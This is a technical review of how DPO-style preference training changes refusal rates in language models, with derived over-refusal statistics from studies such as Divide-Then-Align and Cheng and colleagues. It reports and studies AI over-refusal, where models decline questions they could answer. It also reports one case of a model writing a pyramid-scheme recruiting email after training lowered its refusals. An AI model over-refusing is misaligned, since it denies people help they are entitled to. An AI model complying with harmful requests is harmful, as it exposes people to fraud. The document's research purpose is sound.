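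They showed the effect in a very simple setting. A model read one statement and answered, in a single token, whether it would say something similar. They then ran 100 steps of DPO on that one prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its largest drop. Five steps into training, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average and was among the tokens with the largest gains in all eight stable runs. The reversal had ended by step 25, when the largest gains were in other spellings of "no", such as lowercase "no" with a space before it.

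The explanation involves the vector that the model stores for each token. A token's logit is the dot product of its vector and the model's hidden state, which is the list of numbers the model has computed from the text so far. Training on a pair moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction may barely overlap with the chosen token's vector. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the part of the difference along the vector for "No" had length 0.16, while the part at right angles to it had length 3.14. Training therefore also raises the logit of any token whose vector points in that second direction.

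For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score for how similar the two responses are to the model, the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES:

$$\text{CHES}=\Big\langle\sum_k h_k^{w},\;\sum_{k} h_{k}^{l}\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_k h_k^{w}\Big\|^2$$

Here $h_k^w$ and $h_k^l$ are the hidden states from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of the chosen and rejected responses. A higher score predicts more displacement. The paper tests this by training three models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, each from a different part of the score range. Ranking the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. In the groups with the lowest scores, the chosen responses became more likely.

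A correct answer and a refusal should usually be dissimilar. On prompts from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have lower similarity scores than pairs with two of the same type. This is evidence against the idea that training on a rejected refusal makes the chosen answer less likely. However, the refusal was the chosen response in those mixed pairs, and swapping the chosen and rejected responses can change the score. The score also tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer than the chosen one, so choosing "Canberra" over a long, apologetic refusal is riskier than choosing a detailed explanation over "I don't know".

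### When both responses are refusals

In the four-response example, suppose the reworded refusal is chosen over "I don't know". If its logit rises by 1 and that of "I don't know" falls by 1, the total probability of refusal goes from 0.50 to about 0.52. Larger changes raise it further, to 0.70 if each logit changes by 2. If only the rejected logit fell, the total would go down. A dataset with many rejected refusals could therefore still increase over-refusal, but the increase would come from the chosen refusals.

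Wen and colleagues similarly write in their survey that preference training can reduce the over-abstention that some instruction tuning causes, but may also produce it if the preference data favour abstention or a reward model overemphasises safety. Their warning is about which responses are preferred and doesn't cover rejected refusals.

When Razin and colleagues trained models on real preference pairs, mostly pairs of refusals, the models refused less often. They sampled two responses from a model to each unsafe SORRY-Bench prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or non-refusal. They always preferred a refusal to a non-refusal, and used a reward model to choose between two responses of the same type. The models already refused most of these prompts, so both responses were refusals in over 70% of the pairs.

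After one pass of DPO over these pairs, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. One of Llama's training prompts asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Both original responses to it were short refusals that offered to help with something else. After training on this and the other pairs, Llama wrote the email.

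The two refusals in that pair also begin with the same word. In the logit calculation, their opposing effects on that first token cancel, so the pair doesn't directly change how likely the model is to begin with it. Any change must come through the shared parameters.

Razin and colleagues also tried several changes to the data and the loss. For each one, the table gives the average change in the log probability of the chosen response and what happened to refusal of unsafe prompts.

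| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell |
| DPO on all pairs, with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose |
| DPO on human-labelled refusals over non-refusals | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |

In the third row, where scores were adjusted for length, the models refused more often even though the chosen refusals lost a lot of probability. Likelihood displacement alone therefore doesn't determine the refusal rate. The rate will fall if a refusal loses probability to harmful answers, but it needn't fall if the probability goes to other refusals.

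Razin and colleagues also trained separately on only the pairs with two refusals and only the pairs with two non-refusals, and refusal fell in both cases. The experiment therefore doesn't show that rejected refusals in particular reduce refusal. The drop after training on two non-refusals also counts against a simple theory that displacement always moves a model toward the opposite type of response, which would predict more refusals in that case.

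The experiment doesn't measure over-refusal, because all the prompts were unsafe and the lost refusals were mostly correct. It does show that training can greatly reduce refusal when most rejected responses are refusals, even if most chosen responses are refusals too. The result could differ for harmless prompts, where the model starts out answering most of the time and the probability could move elsewhere.

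### Why the rejected response dominates the loss

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, argue that the rejected response has too much influence on the DPO loss. The loss approaches its minimum as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, whatever probability the chosen response has, as long as it isn't zero as well. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, compare the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two probabilities:

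$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\pi_\theta(y_w)}=-\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)}$$

The DPO loss has equal and opposite gradients with respect to the log probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. Its gradients with respect to the probabilities themselves are unequal. If "Canberra" has a probability of 0.6 and "I don't know" has 0.01, the loss is 60 times as sensitive to a change in the probability of "I don't know". This ratio overstates the imbalance, because training doesn't adjust the probabilities directly.

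The imbalance still exists because a log probability can fall without limit but can't rise above zero. In the four-response example, the correct answer starts at a probability of 0.30, so raising it to 1 would add only 1.2 to $u$. For $u$ to reach 22, the rest must come from lowering the rejected response's probability. A long answer starts with a much lower probability, so its log probability has more room to rise.

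DPO can lower the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response. Cho and colleagues trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 passes. The log probability of both responses fell, and that of the rejected response fell faster, so responses outside the pairs must have gained probability. Few developers would repeat the same data 100 times, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary training.

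Yan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a toy network with four prompts and ten responses. The chosen responses gained probability at first, then lost it to responses that weren't in the training data. The effect was mild when both the chosen and rejected responses started with a probability of 0.12, as if the model had written them itself. In that case, the best responses peaked at about 0.6. Yan and colleagues say the toy network exaggerates the effect.

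If both responses lose probability, the effect on over-refusal depends on which other responses gain it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect", in which pushing down an already unlikely response concentrates probability on the most likely ones. This could in principle raise refusal. Suppose the four-response model usually words its refusals differently, so that the reworded refusal has a probability of 0.45 and "I don't know" only 0.05. A gradient step of size 1 on the rejected term alone lowers the logit of "I don't know" by 0.95 and raises every other logit by that response's current probability, so the reworded refusal gains the most. The new probabilities are about 0.29 for the correct answer, 0.18 for the wrong one, 0.01 for "I don't know" and 0.51 for the reworded refusal, which raises the total probability of refusal from 0.50 to 0.53.

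This is the strongest argument that rejected refusals raise over-refusal, but it depends on the rejected term acting alone. If the correct answer's logit is also raised as usual, the increases in the other logits cancel and the total probability of refusal falls to 0.32. In a real model, the cancellation is exact only while the two responses share the same preceding text. This is always true at the first token, which often determines whether the model answers or refuses. The squeezing effect is therefore more likely to change how a refusal continues than whether it begins, unless updates at later tokens also affect the first token through shared parameters.

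The calculation suggests that refusals the model rarely writes, such as another model's, should be riskier as rejected responses than its own. To test this, an experimenter could train two copies of a model on the same preferred answers, one with its own refusals as the rejected responses and the other with another model's, and measure over-refusal in both.

Several proposed losses limit the push on the rejected response. Cho and colleagues replace its probability in the loss with a mixture:

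$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l\mid x)=\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

When $\lambda$ is 0.5, the mixture can't go below half the reference model's probability. If "I don't know" starts at 0.35, lowering it to zero only halves the mixture's value, so any further reduction in the loss has to come from raising the chosen response's probability. Cho and colleagues prove that, for a dataset with one pair and a loss that falls at every step, the chosen response keeps at least a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its starting probability. Under those conditions, a correct answer that starts at 0.30 can't fall below 0.15.

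On an instruction-following benchmark, the bounded loss scored 27.15 with the small Qwen model, compared with 25.25 for DPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 74.28, compared with 72.73 for DPO. These are single runs, and Cho and colleagues didn't measure refusals. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the push against a rejected response only once that response has become very unlikely. When the rejected response is a refusal, both methods should reduce the risk of squeezing, but they don't remove the initial push against refusing.

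### Pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly

A model that over-refuses often gives the refusal in a pair a higher probability than the correct answer. These pairs most need correction, but DPO can reduce their weight too early. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this "premature satisfaction". It happens because DPO measures improvement relative to the reference model, while the responses a user gets depend on their absolute probabilities.

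In the paper's example, $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model's log probability for the chosen response is 3 lower than for the rejected one. If the rejected response is a refusal, the reference model is about 20 times as likely to produce that refusal as the chosen response. Training then reduces the gap to 1, so the refusal is still 2.7 times as likely. Because the gap has shrunk by 2, the weight has already fallen from 0.5 to 0.12.

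Training has still made the model refuse less. If the answer and the refusal were the only two possible responses, the refusal rate would have fallen from 95% to 73%. The fading signal explains why a model might still over-refuse after training on rejected refusals, but not why it would over-refuse more. How much the signal fades also depends on $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the same improvement would lower the weight only to 0.45.

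Wrongly ranked pairs are common in general preference data. Yuan and colleagues tested three reference models based on Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. Even the best of them, which had already had another form of preference training, gave the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one in about 45% of pairs. They didn't separate refusals from other responses, so the share could be higher or lower when the rejected response is a refusal.

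DPO also doesn't correct many of these rankings. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) tracked 1,000 training pairs while Pythia-2.8B trained for five passes over the data. The loss fell steadily, but before the model began to overfit, DPO rarely reversed a wrong ranking and mostly widened the gap in pairs the model already ranked correctly. But a ranking compares only two specific texts, so the total probability of refusing can fall a long way even while a particular refusal remains more likely than a particular answer.

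Yuan and colleagues propose changing the DPO loss only for pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly, treating the two responses as if they had started out equally likely. In the example above, this raises the weight from 0.12 to 0.73, so the push against the refusal stays strong until the answer becomes more likely than the refusal. Their method improved on DPO by an average of 41.2% in relative terms on general instruction-following benchmarks. If it has the same effect on refusals, it should reduce over-refusal more than DPO does on the same pairs.

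*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) adds a third response to each pair, which the reference model generates by choosing its most likely token at every step. As long as the model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, the loss also penalises this third response. For a model that refuses by default, the third response would often be a refusal in the model's usual wording. The penalty would then apply to a refusal that the model writes itself, even if the rejected refusal in the dataset came from another source.

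## "I don't know" as the rejected answer in question answering

Several research groups have trained models on preference pairs in which "I don't know" loses to a correct answer. They had used SFT on abstentions to teach models to abstain when they lack the answer, but this also made the models decline questions they could answer. The pairs were meant to correct that. All of these datasets also contain pairs in which "I don't know" beats a wrong answer, so the experiments show the combined effect of both kinds of pairs. Over-refusal rates have to be calculated from the published figures.

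### Separating known from unknown questions

To build such pairs, a researcher first has to find out which questions the model can answer. In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-7b-chat each question in TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, ten times with random sampling. They counted a response as correct if it contained the reference answer, a check that agrees with human judges about 90% of the time on this dataset. They labelled a question "known" if all ten responses were correct and "unknown" otherwise.

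Each question's label determines its preference pair. For a known question, the chosen response is a correct answer that the model wrote, and the rejected response is a fixed statement that the question is beyond the model's knowledge. For an unknown question, the chosen response is that fixed statement, and the rejected response is one of the model's wrong answers.

This threshold is strict. If the model gets a question right nine times out of ten, the question is "unknown" and the pair favours refusing it. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, treat these in-between questions differently. If $N_c$ of $N$ sampled responses are correct, their rule is

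$$\text{pair}=\begin{cases}\text{correct answer}\succ\text{refusal} & \text{if } N_c=N\\ \text{correct answer}\succ\text{wrong answer} & \text{if } 1\le N_c<N\\ \text{refusal}\succ\text{wrong answer} & \text{if } N_c=0\end{cases}$$

where $\succ$ means "is preferred to". A refusal is never chosen for a question that the model got right even once. A third version comes from Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, who applied the method to models that answer questions about images. They use two classes, like Cheng and colleagues, but count a question as known from seven correct samples out of ten.

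The same question can therefore produce opposite pairs:

| Correct samples out of 10 | Cheng and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Song, Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | correct over refusal | correct over refusal | correct over refusal |
| 7 | refusal over wrong | correct over wrong | correct over refusal |
| 3 | refusal over wrong | correct over wrong | refusal over wrong |
| 0 | refusal over wrong | refusal over wrong | refusal over wrong |

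The threshold also affects which refusals count as over-refusal. With a threshold of ten out of ten, declining a question the model usually, but not always, gets right counts as correct abstention, so the over-refusal rates below would be higher under a looser definition of "known".

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) tests for unnecessary refusals without needing labels in advance. The model may refuse questions on the first pass, but must answer those same questions on the second. A correct answer on the second pass suggests that the refusal was unnecessary, although it could be a lucky guess. An advantage of this method is that it tests the model that refused, whereas labels from repeated sampling describe the model before training.

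### Over-refusal after SFT on "I don't know" responses

Cheng and colleagues first tried SFT alone, training the model to answer known questions correctly and give the fixed refusal to unknown ones. Known questions made up 45.05% of the TriviaQA test set. The trained model refused 43% of them (19.24% of the whole set), which is its over-refusal rate.

The labels have to come from the model being trained. When Cheng and colleagues trained the same Llama model on labels made for other models, wrongful refusals rose from 19.24% of all test questions to 27.68% with Mistral-7B's labels and 36.37% with Baichuan2-7B's. Those two datasets also contained many more "I don't know" responses, so the mismatch in knowledge may not be the only cause.

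SFT can also spread refusals to other kinds of question. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on the chosen responses to 10,000 arithmetic questions, then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The model refused 79.8% of the problems, up from 53.9% before fine-tuning, and its correct answers fell from 10.4% to 4.7%. (These refusal rates are the share of responses that were either correct or refusals, minus the share that were correct.) The model trained with their own method refused only 42.6%, but its training had included GSM8K prompts, while SFT had not.

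In *GRAIT*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use gradients to explain the problem. They measure the influence of one training example on another as the inner product of the two loss gradients, multiplied by the learning rate. For each unknown question with "I don't know" as its response, they calculated the influence on giving that response to other unknown questions, which is the aim of the training, and to known questions, which is over-refusal. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the correlation between the two influences was 0.886. The examples that teach a model most about abstaining are therefore mostly the ones that teach it to over-refuse. Chen and colleagues found a similar overlap between the gradients for harmful prompts and those for harmless prompts that resemble them.

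GRAIT selects the examples with the most influence on abstention and gives more weight to those with a larger gap between the two influences. On MMLU, it reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's wrong answers from 33.1% to 6.9%, but correct answers also fell, from 66.8% to 50.4%. R-Tuning, an earlier SFT method, kept more answers correct (63.9%) but got more wrong (21.6%). GRAIT does better on a combined score that rewards avoiding errors. The weighting is the part meant to reduce over-refusal, but removing it lowered correct answers only slightly, to 49.6%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that over-refusal can be reduced but not eliminated.

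The choice of known questions had a much larger effect. GRAIT uses the known questions that the model answers most reliably. When these were replaced with the ones it answers least reliably, 64.0% of answers were correct and 25.3% were wrong. Examples near the boundary between known and unknown questions seem to discourage refusal most, including refusal of questions that the model would get wrong.

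### Results with preference pairs

For DPO, Cheng and colleagues ran SFT on half of their data, sampled responses from the resulting model on the other half, and built pairs from these. They also trained a reward model on the pairs and used its scores in two other methods. Best-of-ten sampling generates ten responses and outputs the one with the highest score. PPO, a reinforcement learning method, trains the model to write high-scoring responses. The table gives each outcome as a percentage of all test questions. Natural Questions is a set of real Google queries that the models had not trained on.

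| Method | TriviaQA: correct answers | TriviaQA: correct abstentions | Natural Questions: correct answers | Natural Questions: correct abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.36 | 29.58 | 19.75 | 41.72 |
| SFT | 28.57 | 46.19 | 15.93 | 53.99 |
| DPO | 39.30 | 38.59 | 20.91 | 45.60 |
| Best of ten | 38.37 | 40.59 | 20.55 | 47.40 |
| PPO | 35.90 | 40.57 | 23.13 | 42.08 |

All three methods that use the pairs gave more correct answers than SFT on both datasets, and Cheng and colleagues report that DPO reduced wrongful refusals. The totals allow a rough estimate of the reduction. The SFT model answered known questions amounting to 25.81% of the test set and unknown questions amounting to 8.76%. If it got all the known ones right, its other correct answers (2.76% of the test set) came from unknown questions, a success rate of about 32%. The DPO model answered unknown questions amounting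 to 16.36% of the test set. At the same success rate, these account for about 5.2 points of its correct answers, which leaves 34.1 points from known questions. It would then have refused about 24% of the known questions, compared with 43% for SFT. The estimate is sensitive to the success rate, and the totals alone would allow DPO's refusal rate on known questions to be anywhere from 13% to 49%.

But the DPO model also abstained on fewer of the unknown TriviaQA questions, 70% compared with 84% for the SFT model. Whether DPO is better overall depends on the mix of known and unknown questions. Cheng and colleagues count both correct answers and correct abstentions in a "truthful" rate, which rose on TriviaQA from 74.75% with SFT to 77.89% with DPO. On Natural Questions it fell from 69.92% to 66.51%, because about three quarters of those questions were unknown and the lost abstentions outweighed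 the extra correct answers. The lower truthful rate there doesn't mean more over-refusal, since the DPO model gave more correct answers than the SFT model.

The DPO model still abstained about 98% of the time on ALCUNA, whose questions are about invented entities, as did the SFT model.

The comparison between SFT and DPO doesn't isolate the effect of DPO, because the two models also differed in how much SFT they had. Cheng and colleagues also added a small SFT term to the DPO loss, with a weight of 0.01, because the DPO model sometimes failed to reproduce the fixed refusal sentence. Without the term, the truthful rate on TriviaQA was only 66.14%. They detected refusals by searching for the fixed sentence, so some of the apparent drop could be reworded refusals that counted as wrong answers. With a threshold of five correct samples out of ten, the model reproduced the sentence reliably and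 did slightly better without the SFT term, at 74.28% compared with 72.39%.

Xu and colleagues used their three-way rule to train a reward model, then trained Llama 2 against it with PPO. Their second model serves as a control, since it used the same training prompts but a reward model trained only on general preferences for helpfulness. On TriviaQA, the control refused 11.6% of questions and answered 51.7% correctly, while the model trained with the three-way pairs refused 31.8% and answered 50.1% correctly. Refusals were 20 points higher but correct answers were less than two points lower, so most of the extra refusals must have replaced wrong answers.

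In their tests, adding such pairs shifted the reward model's preference toward refusing. On GSM8K problems that Llama could reliably solve, the general reward model ranked the correct answer above the refusal 95.0% of the time. Training on pairs from both arithmetic and GSM8K lowered this to 70.6% and raised the share of unsolvable problems on which the model ranked the refusal above a wrong answer from 27.3% to 64.9%. The shift occurred even though the added data included pairs in which a refusal lost to a correct answer. The pairs that favour refusals are the likely cause, because they run against the general reward model's preference for answering.

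### Divide-Then-Align

*Divide-Then-Align* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed ablations, which are runs that each leave out one part of the training. Its models use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. The models can answer from the passages or from what they learned in training, so a question is unanswerable only if both sources lack the answer.

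They tested the model's own knowledge with ten samples per question, without any passages, and required all ten to be correct. GPT-4o judged whether the passages contained or implied the answer. It agreed with human annotators on 93% of 100 checked examples. The two tests sort questions into four quadrants, each with its own pairs:

| Source of the answer | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Model and passages | correct answer | "I don't know" |
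| Model only | correct answer | wrong answer written with misleading passages; "I don't know" |
| Passages only | correct answer | wrong answer written with the passages; wrong answer written without them; "I don't know" |
| Neither | "I don't know" | wrong answer written with passages; wrong answer written without them; the correct answer |

The last row is unusual because the rejected answer is correct. Sun and colleagues rejected it because a correct answer without any support would be a guess, and rewarding it could encourage more guessing.

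In their experiments on dataset size and loss weights, they set the share of training examples in which "I don't know" is the chosen response to 0.7, so a refusal was chosen more than twice as often as an answer. Raising the share up to 0.7 improved abstention but lowered the proportion of answerable questions that the model got right. Above 0.7, the model abstained too much and the quality of its abstentions fell.

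The training loss has three parts. The first is the DPO loss, which, because of its shape, mostly lowered the probability of rejected responses. Sun and colleagues added the second part, an SFT loss on the chosen responses, to address this imbalance. The third part trains the model to predict which quadrant a question belongs to.

#### Deriving the over-refusal rate

Sun and colleagues report abstention recall and precision. We can calculate an over-refusal rate from these if we know what share of the test questions were answerable. Their starting model, a version of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned to cope with irrelevant passages, never abstained. It answered 46.2% of all questions correctly and 70.2% of the answerable ones, so the answerable share is 46.2 divided by 70.2, or 65.8%.

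The rest is arithmetic. Out of 1,000 test questions, 658 were answerable and 342 were not. After the full training, abstention recall was 65.0%, so the model correctly abstained on about 222 questions. Precision was 61.7%, so it abstained on about 360 in total. The other 138 abstentions were wrongful, and 138 out of 658 is 21%. In general, with recall $r$, precision $p$ and answerable share $s$,

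$$\text{over-refusal rate}=r\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)\frac{1-s}{s}$$

The last column of the table applies this formula to each run on Llama-2-7B. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Abstention recall | Abstention precision | Over-refusal (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | – | 0 |
| Full method | 65.0 | 61.7 | 21 |
| No wrong answers among rejected responses | 38.5 | 80.6 | 5 |
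| No DPO loss | 78.6 | 43.1 | 54 |
| No SFT loss | 3.5 | 76.6 | 1 |
| No "model and passages" questions | 61.5 | 53.9 | 27 |
| No "model only" questions | 77.7 | 55.7 | 32 |
| No "passages only" questions | 58.7 | 56.5 | 23 |
| No "neither" questions | 0 | – | 0 |
| SFT alone | 80.7 | 42.9 | 56 |
| SFT alone, three examples in the prompt | 53.1 | 63.6 | 16 |

By the same calculation, the full method's over-refusal rate is about 12% with Llama-2-13B and 17% with Llama-3-8B. Each result is from a single run, so small differences could be noise.

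#### What the ablations say about rejected refusals

The full method raised over-refusal from 0% to 21%, even though "I don't know" was a rejected response in three of the four quadrants. The abstentions came from the "neither" questions, the only quadrant where "I don't know" was the chosen response. In a run without those questions, "I don't know" was still rejected in the other three quadrants, and the model never abstained. If rejected refusals caused over-refusal by themselves, some should have appeared in that run. This is fairly strong evidence against that claim, though the starting model never abstained either, so training had few refusals to redirect.

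Over-refusal was 54% when the model trained on the same chosen responses without the DPO loss. Adding the DPO loss reduced it to 21%, and removing the wrong answers from the rejected responses reduced it to 5%. That removal left "I don't know" as the only rejected response on answerable questions, so over-refusal was lower when refusals made up a larger share of the rejected responses.

However, that run also removed the wrong answers from unanswerable questions, where they had been rejected in favor of "I don't know". The only pairs left for those questions compared "I don't know" with the correct answer. This weakened the training toward abstention, and recall fell from 65.0% to 38.5%. Over-refusal therefore fell partly because the model abstained less in general. Removing either type of wrong answer alone had a smaller effect, with derived over-refusal rates of 10% and 13%.

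Sun and colleagues didn't run the most informative ablation, which would remove only the rejected "I don't know" responses. The closest is the run without "model and passages" questions, because "I don't know" is the only rejected response in that quadrant. Over-refusal rose from 21% to 27% in that run, as expected if those pairs had been reducing it. But removing the quadrant also removes its chosen answers, which the SFT loss would have reinforced. Removing either of the other two answerable quadrants has the same problem, and it also removes rejected wrong answers.

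The run without the SFT loss attempted nearly every question, so it had almost no over-refusal, but it gave more wrong answers. It answered only 54.6% of answerable questions correctly, compared with 63.7% for the full method and 70.2% for the starting model.

The last row of the table shows that prompting can also reduce over-refusal, even in a model that never trained on rejected responses. Adding three worked examples to the SFT model's prompt, two with answers and one with an abstention, cut the derived rate from 56% to 16%. However, the prompted model was less accurate overall than the full method and abstained on fewer of the unanswerable questions.

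Wrong labels also raised over-refusal. The derived rate rose to 33% when Sun and colleagues labelled questions by the passages alone, ignoring the model's own knowledge, and to 38% when they labelled them by the model's knowledge alone. In both cases, training favoured "I don't know" for some questions the model could have answered from the ignored source.

Training on pairs that reject "I don't know" for simple questions may do little to prevent over-refusal on harder kinds of question. On HotpotQA, where answers require combining facts from several passages, a model trained on the original three datasets had a derived over-refusal rate of 43%. A model trained on pairs from HotpotQA had a rate of 14%, with similar abstention recall.

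### Choosing rejected responses by error type

In the datasets described so far, researchers decided in advance where "I don't know" would be the rejected response. In *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) instead collected mistakes that a model made. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, gave it about 70,000 combinations of questions and documents, and sorted its faulty responses into five types. Their method, Trust-Align, treats a question as answerable only if the documents support at least one claim in the reference answer, whatever the model knows. The same labels therefore work for any model.

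The 40,985 faulty responses contained these errors, and some had more than one:

| Error | Responses |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate claims | 14,783 |
| Answering an unanswerable question | 13,067 |
| Redundant citations | 12,656 |
| Citations that don't support the claim | 9,592 |
| Refusing an answerable question | 8,786 |

Refusals were 21% of all the faulty responses, but that total includes 13,067 responses to unanswerable questions. Of the other 27,918, which were the rejected responses to answerable questions, 31% were refusals.

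Song, Sim and colleagues then scored each response for severity and kept the worst half, separately for answerable and unanswerable questions, which gave about 19,000 pairs. The selection may have changed the share of refusals, because a wrongful refusal always adds 0.5 to the score, while a citation error or an inaccurate claim adds more or less depending on how bad it is. On answerable questions, the chosen response was an answer that GPT-4 had assembled from the reference claims, and on unanswerable ones it was a refusal.

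After DPO on these pairs, models from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families beat the baselines on overall trustworthiness in 26 of 27 combinations of model family and dataset, and their decisions about when to refuse improved in all 27. The score for those decisions averages one F1 score for refusing and one for answering, so an improvement could come from fewer wrongful refusals, more correct ones, or both. The results show that models can train on many rejected refusals and still get better at deciding when to refuse. They don't isolate what the rejected refusals contributed, because the baselines were different methods, such as prompting and other fine-tuned systems.

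### Later work

Song, Hu and colleagues ran the closest replication of Cheng and colleagues' experiment, using images. They trained two LLaVA-1.5 models on 20,000 pairs. About 60% of the questions were known, so "I don't know" was the rejected response in most pairs. They started DPO from the SFT model. They also tried CPO, which drops the reference model, and ORPO, which combines an SFT loss with a penalty on the rejected response. The table shows results for prompts without examples, with correct answers and correct abstentions as percentages of all test questions.

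| Training | 7B: correct answers | 7B: correct abstentions | 13B: correct answers | 13B: correct abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 1.8 | 49.9 | 4.3 |
| SFT | 34.4 | 32.7 | 34.4 | 39.1 |
| DPO | 51.9 | 5.5 | 50.2 | 6.7 |
| CPO | 44.4 | 13.9 | 44.9 | 19.0 |
| ORPO | 45.9 | 14.1 | 45.8 | 20.4 |

DPO restored all the correct answers lost in SFT, but it also removed most of the abstentions. The 7B model abstained on 82% of unknown questions after SFT and on only 14% after DPO (5.5% of all questions, divided by the 40% that were unknown). DPO produced too few refusals, so its truthful rate was lower than SFT's, at 57.4% compared with 67.1%.

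This resembles Sun and colleagues' run without the SFT loss, where abstention recall fell to 3.5%. The DPO loss on images also had no SFT term. ORPO, which has one, kept more than twice as many abstentions. When the same sentence is the rejected response to most questions and the chosen response to the rest, DPO may lower its probability for all of them unless something else counteracts this. The larger share of rejected refusals could also have contributed, but no experiment here varied that share on its own.

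The prompt also had a large effect on the truthful rate. With a few examples in the prompt, the 13B model's rate was 67.3% after SFT, 71.1% after DPO and 76.6% after ORPO. The 7B model's rate was still slightly lower after DPO (63.1%) than after SFT (64.4%).

LLaVA-1.5 was already old when this study came out, and the other language models in these preference experiments date from 2024 or earlier. All of these models have 13 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models may be better at separating known from unknown questions. In Cheng and colleagues' SFT experiments, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had a truthful rate of 80.55%, compared with 74.75% for the smallest version. It isn't clear how much a current frontier model would over-refuse after the same training.

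Small models can over-refuse without any training on abstentions. *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a small model prompted to refuse if the context was insufficient often declined legal questions even when the context contained the answer. Without that instruction, it almost always answered those questions, so the refusals didn't come from an inability to find the answer. The paper proposes DPO, hypothesizing that it would reduce these refusals and increase correct ones.

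*Abstain-R1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs. It rewards a 3-billion-parameter model for abstaining on unanswerable questions and for correctly explaining what is missing. The paper reports that this improves abstention while preserving correct answering. Because the method has no rejected responses, any remaining over-refusal must come from the rewards or from the model's earlier training.

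## Training data in which refusals are never rejected

The datasets that teach models to say "I don't know" include refusals as the chosen response to some questions and the rejected response to others. Other datasets have no rejected refusals. If rejected refusals were the cause of over-refusal, models trained on the datasets without them should not over-refuse.

### Why a model that always refuses satisfies every pair

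Suppose every prompt in a dataset is a question the model can't answer, every chosen response is a refusal, and every rejected response is an attempted answer. A model that refuses only questions like these and a model that refuses everything would both rank every pair correctly. The loss can't separate the two because the data contain no question that the model should answer.

A simplified model shows what rejected refusals would add. Suppose training can change only one number, $b$, which it adds to the log odds of refusing on every prompt. (The odds of refusing are the probability of refusing divided by the probability of answering.) The margin $u$ in the DPO loss is then $b$ when a refusal beats an answer and $-b$ when an answer beats a refusal. If the refusal is the rejected response in a share $f$ of the pairs, the average loss is

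$$\mathcal{L}(b)=-(1-f)\log\sigma(\beta b)-f\log\sigma(-\beta b)$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(\beta b)=1-f$. If $f$ is 0.1, refusing more often on every prompt can bring the loss down to 0.33 but no further. To get below that, the model has to learn which questions it should answer. If $f$ is 0, the loss approaches zero as $b$ grows, and the model never has to learn the difference.

A few rejected refusals don't guarantee that the model will avoid over-refusal. With $f$ at 0.1 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss is lowest when $b$ is about 22, which would make the model refuse almost everything. The rejected refusals help only if the model uses them to tell the two kinds of question apart.

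Pairs that rank one answer above another don't directly penalize refusal either. Adding $b$ lowers the probability of both answers by the same factor, so the loss on these pairs doesn't depend on the refusal rate. They can still reduce refusal indirectly, by making the chosen answer more likely.

A real model has many parameters and may learn something narrower than "always refuse". To find out, an experimenter has to test it on questions it should answer. If the test has only unanswerable questions, the refusal rate is the same as abstention recall, and the over-refusal rate is undefined because its denominator, the number of answerable questions, is zero.

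### MoHoBench

*MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) is a test of this kind for models that read images. Its 12,158 questions about 2,334 images can't be answered from the images alone. Some need outside context, such as why elephants have gathered by the water. Others assume something false about the picture, refer vaguely to "the thing", or ask for a subjective or philosophical judgment. The benchmark includes only questions that at least three of five strong models tried to answer. Across 28 models, the average refusal rate was 21.3%.

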